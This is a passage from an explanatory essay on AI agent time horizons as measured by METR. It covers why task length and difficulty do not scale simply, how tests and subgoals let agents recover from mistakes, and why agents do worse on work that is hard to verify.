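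The agent's own actions don't provide a conversion rate either. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Many short tasks do not add up to one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's 1,729-step lift plan is closer to several hundred short trips than to one long task.

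The difficulty of a task for an AI model does not rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

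Whether a model succeeds depends on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's data at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

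### Why an agent can finish a week's work and fail a puzzle

Most puzzle experiments require a complete answer without tools or feedback, and one wrong move can spoil it. Software agents have much more chance to recover from mistakes, because they can run their programs, read the error messages and change the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

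Subgoals can make a long task feasible by letting an agent recover from mistakes. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. Now divide the task into 20 parts of 50 steps, with a test at the end of each part that always detects a mistake. The agent completes a part correctly about 60% of the time, and when it fails, it goes back to the start of that part. With the same accuracy per step, it can now expect to finish all 20 parts in about 33 attempts, or roughly 1,650 steps.

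This calculation depends on three conditions that software often meets and puzzles often don't.

First, the test has to be accurate. If it misses one faulty part in 20, the chance that the finished work is correct drops to about 53%, because the agent builds later parts on undetected mistakes. Programmers can write tests for many features, but in the Tower of Hanoi, checking that a position is legal doesn't show whether it is closer to the goal.

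The subgoals also have to be compatible. In the three-block puzzle from the beginning, putting B on C achieves half the goal but buries A. In Sokoban, pushing one box onto its goal can block the path of the next. An agent can pass every test along the way and still reach a position from which it can't finish.

Finally, the agent has to be able to undo its mistakes. Developers keep old versions of their code, so they usually lose only time when they make a bad change, but a Sokoban player who has trapped a box must start again. Some software actions are also irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and testing afterwards can't undo them.

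Agents have been weakest where nobody can easily check the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Besides lacking the feedback that coding provides, these tasks are probably ones the models have practiced less, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers.
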